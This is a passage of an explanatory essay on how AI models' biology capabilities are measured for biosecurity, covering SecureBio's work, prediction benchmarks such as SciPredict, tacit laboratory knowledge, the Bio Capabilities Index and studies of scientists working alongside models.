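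No responsible laboratory would create a dangerous organism to test a prediction, so the experiments have to be harmless, which again makes them proxies for dangerous ones. Skill at predicting their results would matter for misuse mainly because someone who can tell which attempts will fail can skip them.

### How well models predict so far

Donoughe called SecureBio's early work on prediction promising but gave no results. Other groups' results are mixed. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports a study in which models correctly judged 81.4% of the time whether experiments had supported a hypothesis, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists who took part.

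Models did much worse in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. The models had to predict each experiment's outcome from a description, sometimes as a number or in their own words. They got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The format explains part of the difference from the neuroscience study, where guessing between two answers would be right about half the time.

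The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' predictions, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip, even though the two groups' overall accuracy was similar.

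*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. The researchers showed models a series of published results on drugs, gene editing or human genetics and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. Without further training, even leading models were systematically underconfident, and their Brier scores were about the same as if they had always answered with the base rate.

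Models have overtaken specialists on questions with known answers but not, on most of this evidence, at predicting new results. Prediction is therefore a good place to look for tests that leave models room to improve. Both of these recent studies used published experiments, which is cheaper than running new ones, but later models will have been trained on the papers, so the tests will no longer measure prediction. Even without laboratory work, SciPredict cost $336,000, or about $830 a task, compared with about $55 for a WMDP question.

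### Ideas that no experiment can mark

Donoughe said that prediction tasks don't work for a new idea, an insight, a judgement, a research direction or a theory. Their value usually takes a long time to show and is spread over many later results. He added that the most consequential science is of this kind.

In the baking school, a model might suggest that spices are a distraction and that the school should study how flour is stored. The school could not score that advice with a measurement after two hours. It could test particular claims that follow from the advice, but not whether flour storage was the best thing to study.

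SecureBio ran into this difficulty when testing GPT-5.5. Its experts gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, and the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study. This is impressive, since the study had not yet been published and the model can't have copied it from a journal. But the comparison rewards a model for choosing what the scientists chose. If it had proposed something better, the testers would have seen a mismatch and might have needed years to learn that the model was right. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* says that earlier tests "don't quite test" creative solutions to messy research problems, so Anthropic's test uses real datasets. This is closer to research, though analysing a dataset is still a narrower task than deciding which data to collect.

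This gap is awkward for AI companies' policies because Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help experts develop new kinds of threat, and developing those threats depends on ideas and judgement. Mueller and Donoughe called "super-expert capability uplift" the most challenging of the hard cases their team planned to work on in 2026.

### How much of an expert's knowledge can be written down

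Some sceptics tell SecureBio that a model could never exceed an experienced biologist in general, because so much of the biologist's knowledge is manual skill or intuition that nobody can put into words. Donoughe argued for giving tacit knowledge less weight, citing findings that scientists overestimate their abilities, their agreement with each other, and the difficulty of writing down what they know. He still called it an open question how much of their knowledge truly can't be written down.

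Only the last of these findings bears directly on his conclusion. Scientists may overrate their abilities and still have know-how they can't write down. If they agree less than they think, each may even have more private know-how than anyone realised. Donoughe gave no figures for any of the three findings.

In 2025 SecureBio wrote that the skills behind troubleshooting "aren't easily articulated, let alone quantified", but it then announced a test for which virologists had put several hundred pieces of this knowledge into words. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew more of it from laboratory records, using changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments to build 149 tasks. Many of those changes presumably relied on experience that no textbook contains, although the changes themselves were recorded. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2%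 of the marks and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%, so the models could reconstruct a good part of this reasoning but far from all of it. Both tests cover only know-how that somebody managed to record.

The forecasts specialists made before the Active Site trial are evidence on the other side. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median virologist expected 30% of novices with only the internet to complete the core tasks, and 40% of those who also had a model. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. These virologists apparently underestimated how much a beginner lacks after reading the instructions, which is the opposite of the mistake Donoughe describes. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because novices also failed by choosing the wrong materials at a computer.

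In a direct test, experts would first predict how well other people could do a procedure from written guidance alone. They would then write down everything they could, with an interviewer pressing them for details. One group of beginners would work from that text, and another would learn from the experts in person. If the readers did nearly as well as the apprentices, and better than the experts had predicted, Donoughe would be right about that procedure. A large gap that remained after several rounds of improving the instructions would count against him. The result would probably differ between designing an experiment and handling cells, so the test would need to cover several procedures.

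His broader warning that models may soon be able to do nearly all of a scientist's cognitive work depends less on this dispute than it seems to, because a model could surpass scientists at planning and interpretation while people still did the physical work.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

With more than a dozen measures in use, SecureBio also wanted a single figure for the overall trend. In June 2026 it opened a public dashboard of its results, covering nine companies' models and more than three years. The dashboard includes the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests, from laboratory troubleshooting to programming laboratory machines. SecureBio runs the tests with identical settings and calculates the index with the method Epoch AI uses for its general index of AI ability. That method estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model,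 choosing the values that best fit all the scores, so it can place old and new models on the same scale even if they took partly different tests.

The index has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. Because it draws on many tests, a flaw in one is unlikely to explain the rise. SecureBio notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their makers trained them to refuse risky questions.

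On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, or about 48% if refusals count as failures. The newer GPT-5.5 refused about 5% and scored 53.2% on the rest, so it ranks above GPT-5.4 only if refusals count as failures. A drop in the index might therefore mean safer behaviour with no loss of ability. SecureBio could publish a second line for versions without safeguards, at least for the models it can access in that form.

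A single figure also conceals differences that matter for risk. Suppose a project has three steps, and two models give a user these chances of success:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |

The averages are identical, but if the steps are independent, a user of model A is nearly three times as likely to finish. Anyone using the index to decide on safeguards also needs the separate scores.

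A reader of SecureBio's essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The index can't prove this by itself. Researchers would have to run laboratory trials with models at several points on the scale and see whether people were more successful with the higher-scoring models. The Active Site trial provides roughly one such point, for the models of mid-2025. Until there are more, the index is a good record of whether models are becoming more capable, but it provides little evidence of how close they are to being dangerous.

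### The scientist and the model as a pair

Donoughe also proposes studying a scientist and a model working together as seriously as evaluators now study the model alone. He thinks evaluators have been measuring the wrong unit, because scientific knowledge increasingly comes from the two correcting each other as they work.

The score of a scientist working with a model can't be worked out from their separate scores. Suppose the model answers 70% of questions correctly, the scientist answers 40% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them is then right on 82% of questions. The pair scores 82% if the scientist always recognises the better answer, but if the scientist chooses at random whenever they differ, it scores 55%, which is worse than the model alone.

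The experts in SciPredict were good at judging when an experiment's outcome was predictable, which is the skill an expert working with a model needs. An expert with this skill could accept a forecast when the outcome is predictable and run the experiment otherwise. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol gave SecureBio's specialists meaningful help with expert tasks, but they still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

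Existing trials cover only part of this. Scale AI reports that, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with a model beat trained experts on several sets of tasks. Comparing experts with and without a model, on work that is difficult for both groups, is more relevant to the threshold about new threats.

Donoughe wants some of that research to take place in the "messy, complex 'natural habitat' of the lab". Researchers could follow scientists for months, recording which of the model's suggestions they accepted or rejected and what happened next. This would capture habits that a short session misses, though it would still need random assignment to show what the model added. He also argues that safeguards should be designed around how the person and the model behave together, since an automated test sends a model prepared requests and doesn't measure what a person does with the answers.

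Studying pairs still requires an independent way to judge their work. When a leading scientist and a stronger model disagree, there may be no third expert qualified to say which is right, and the researchers will again have to wait for an experiment.
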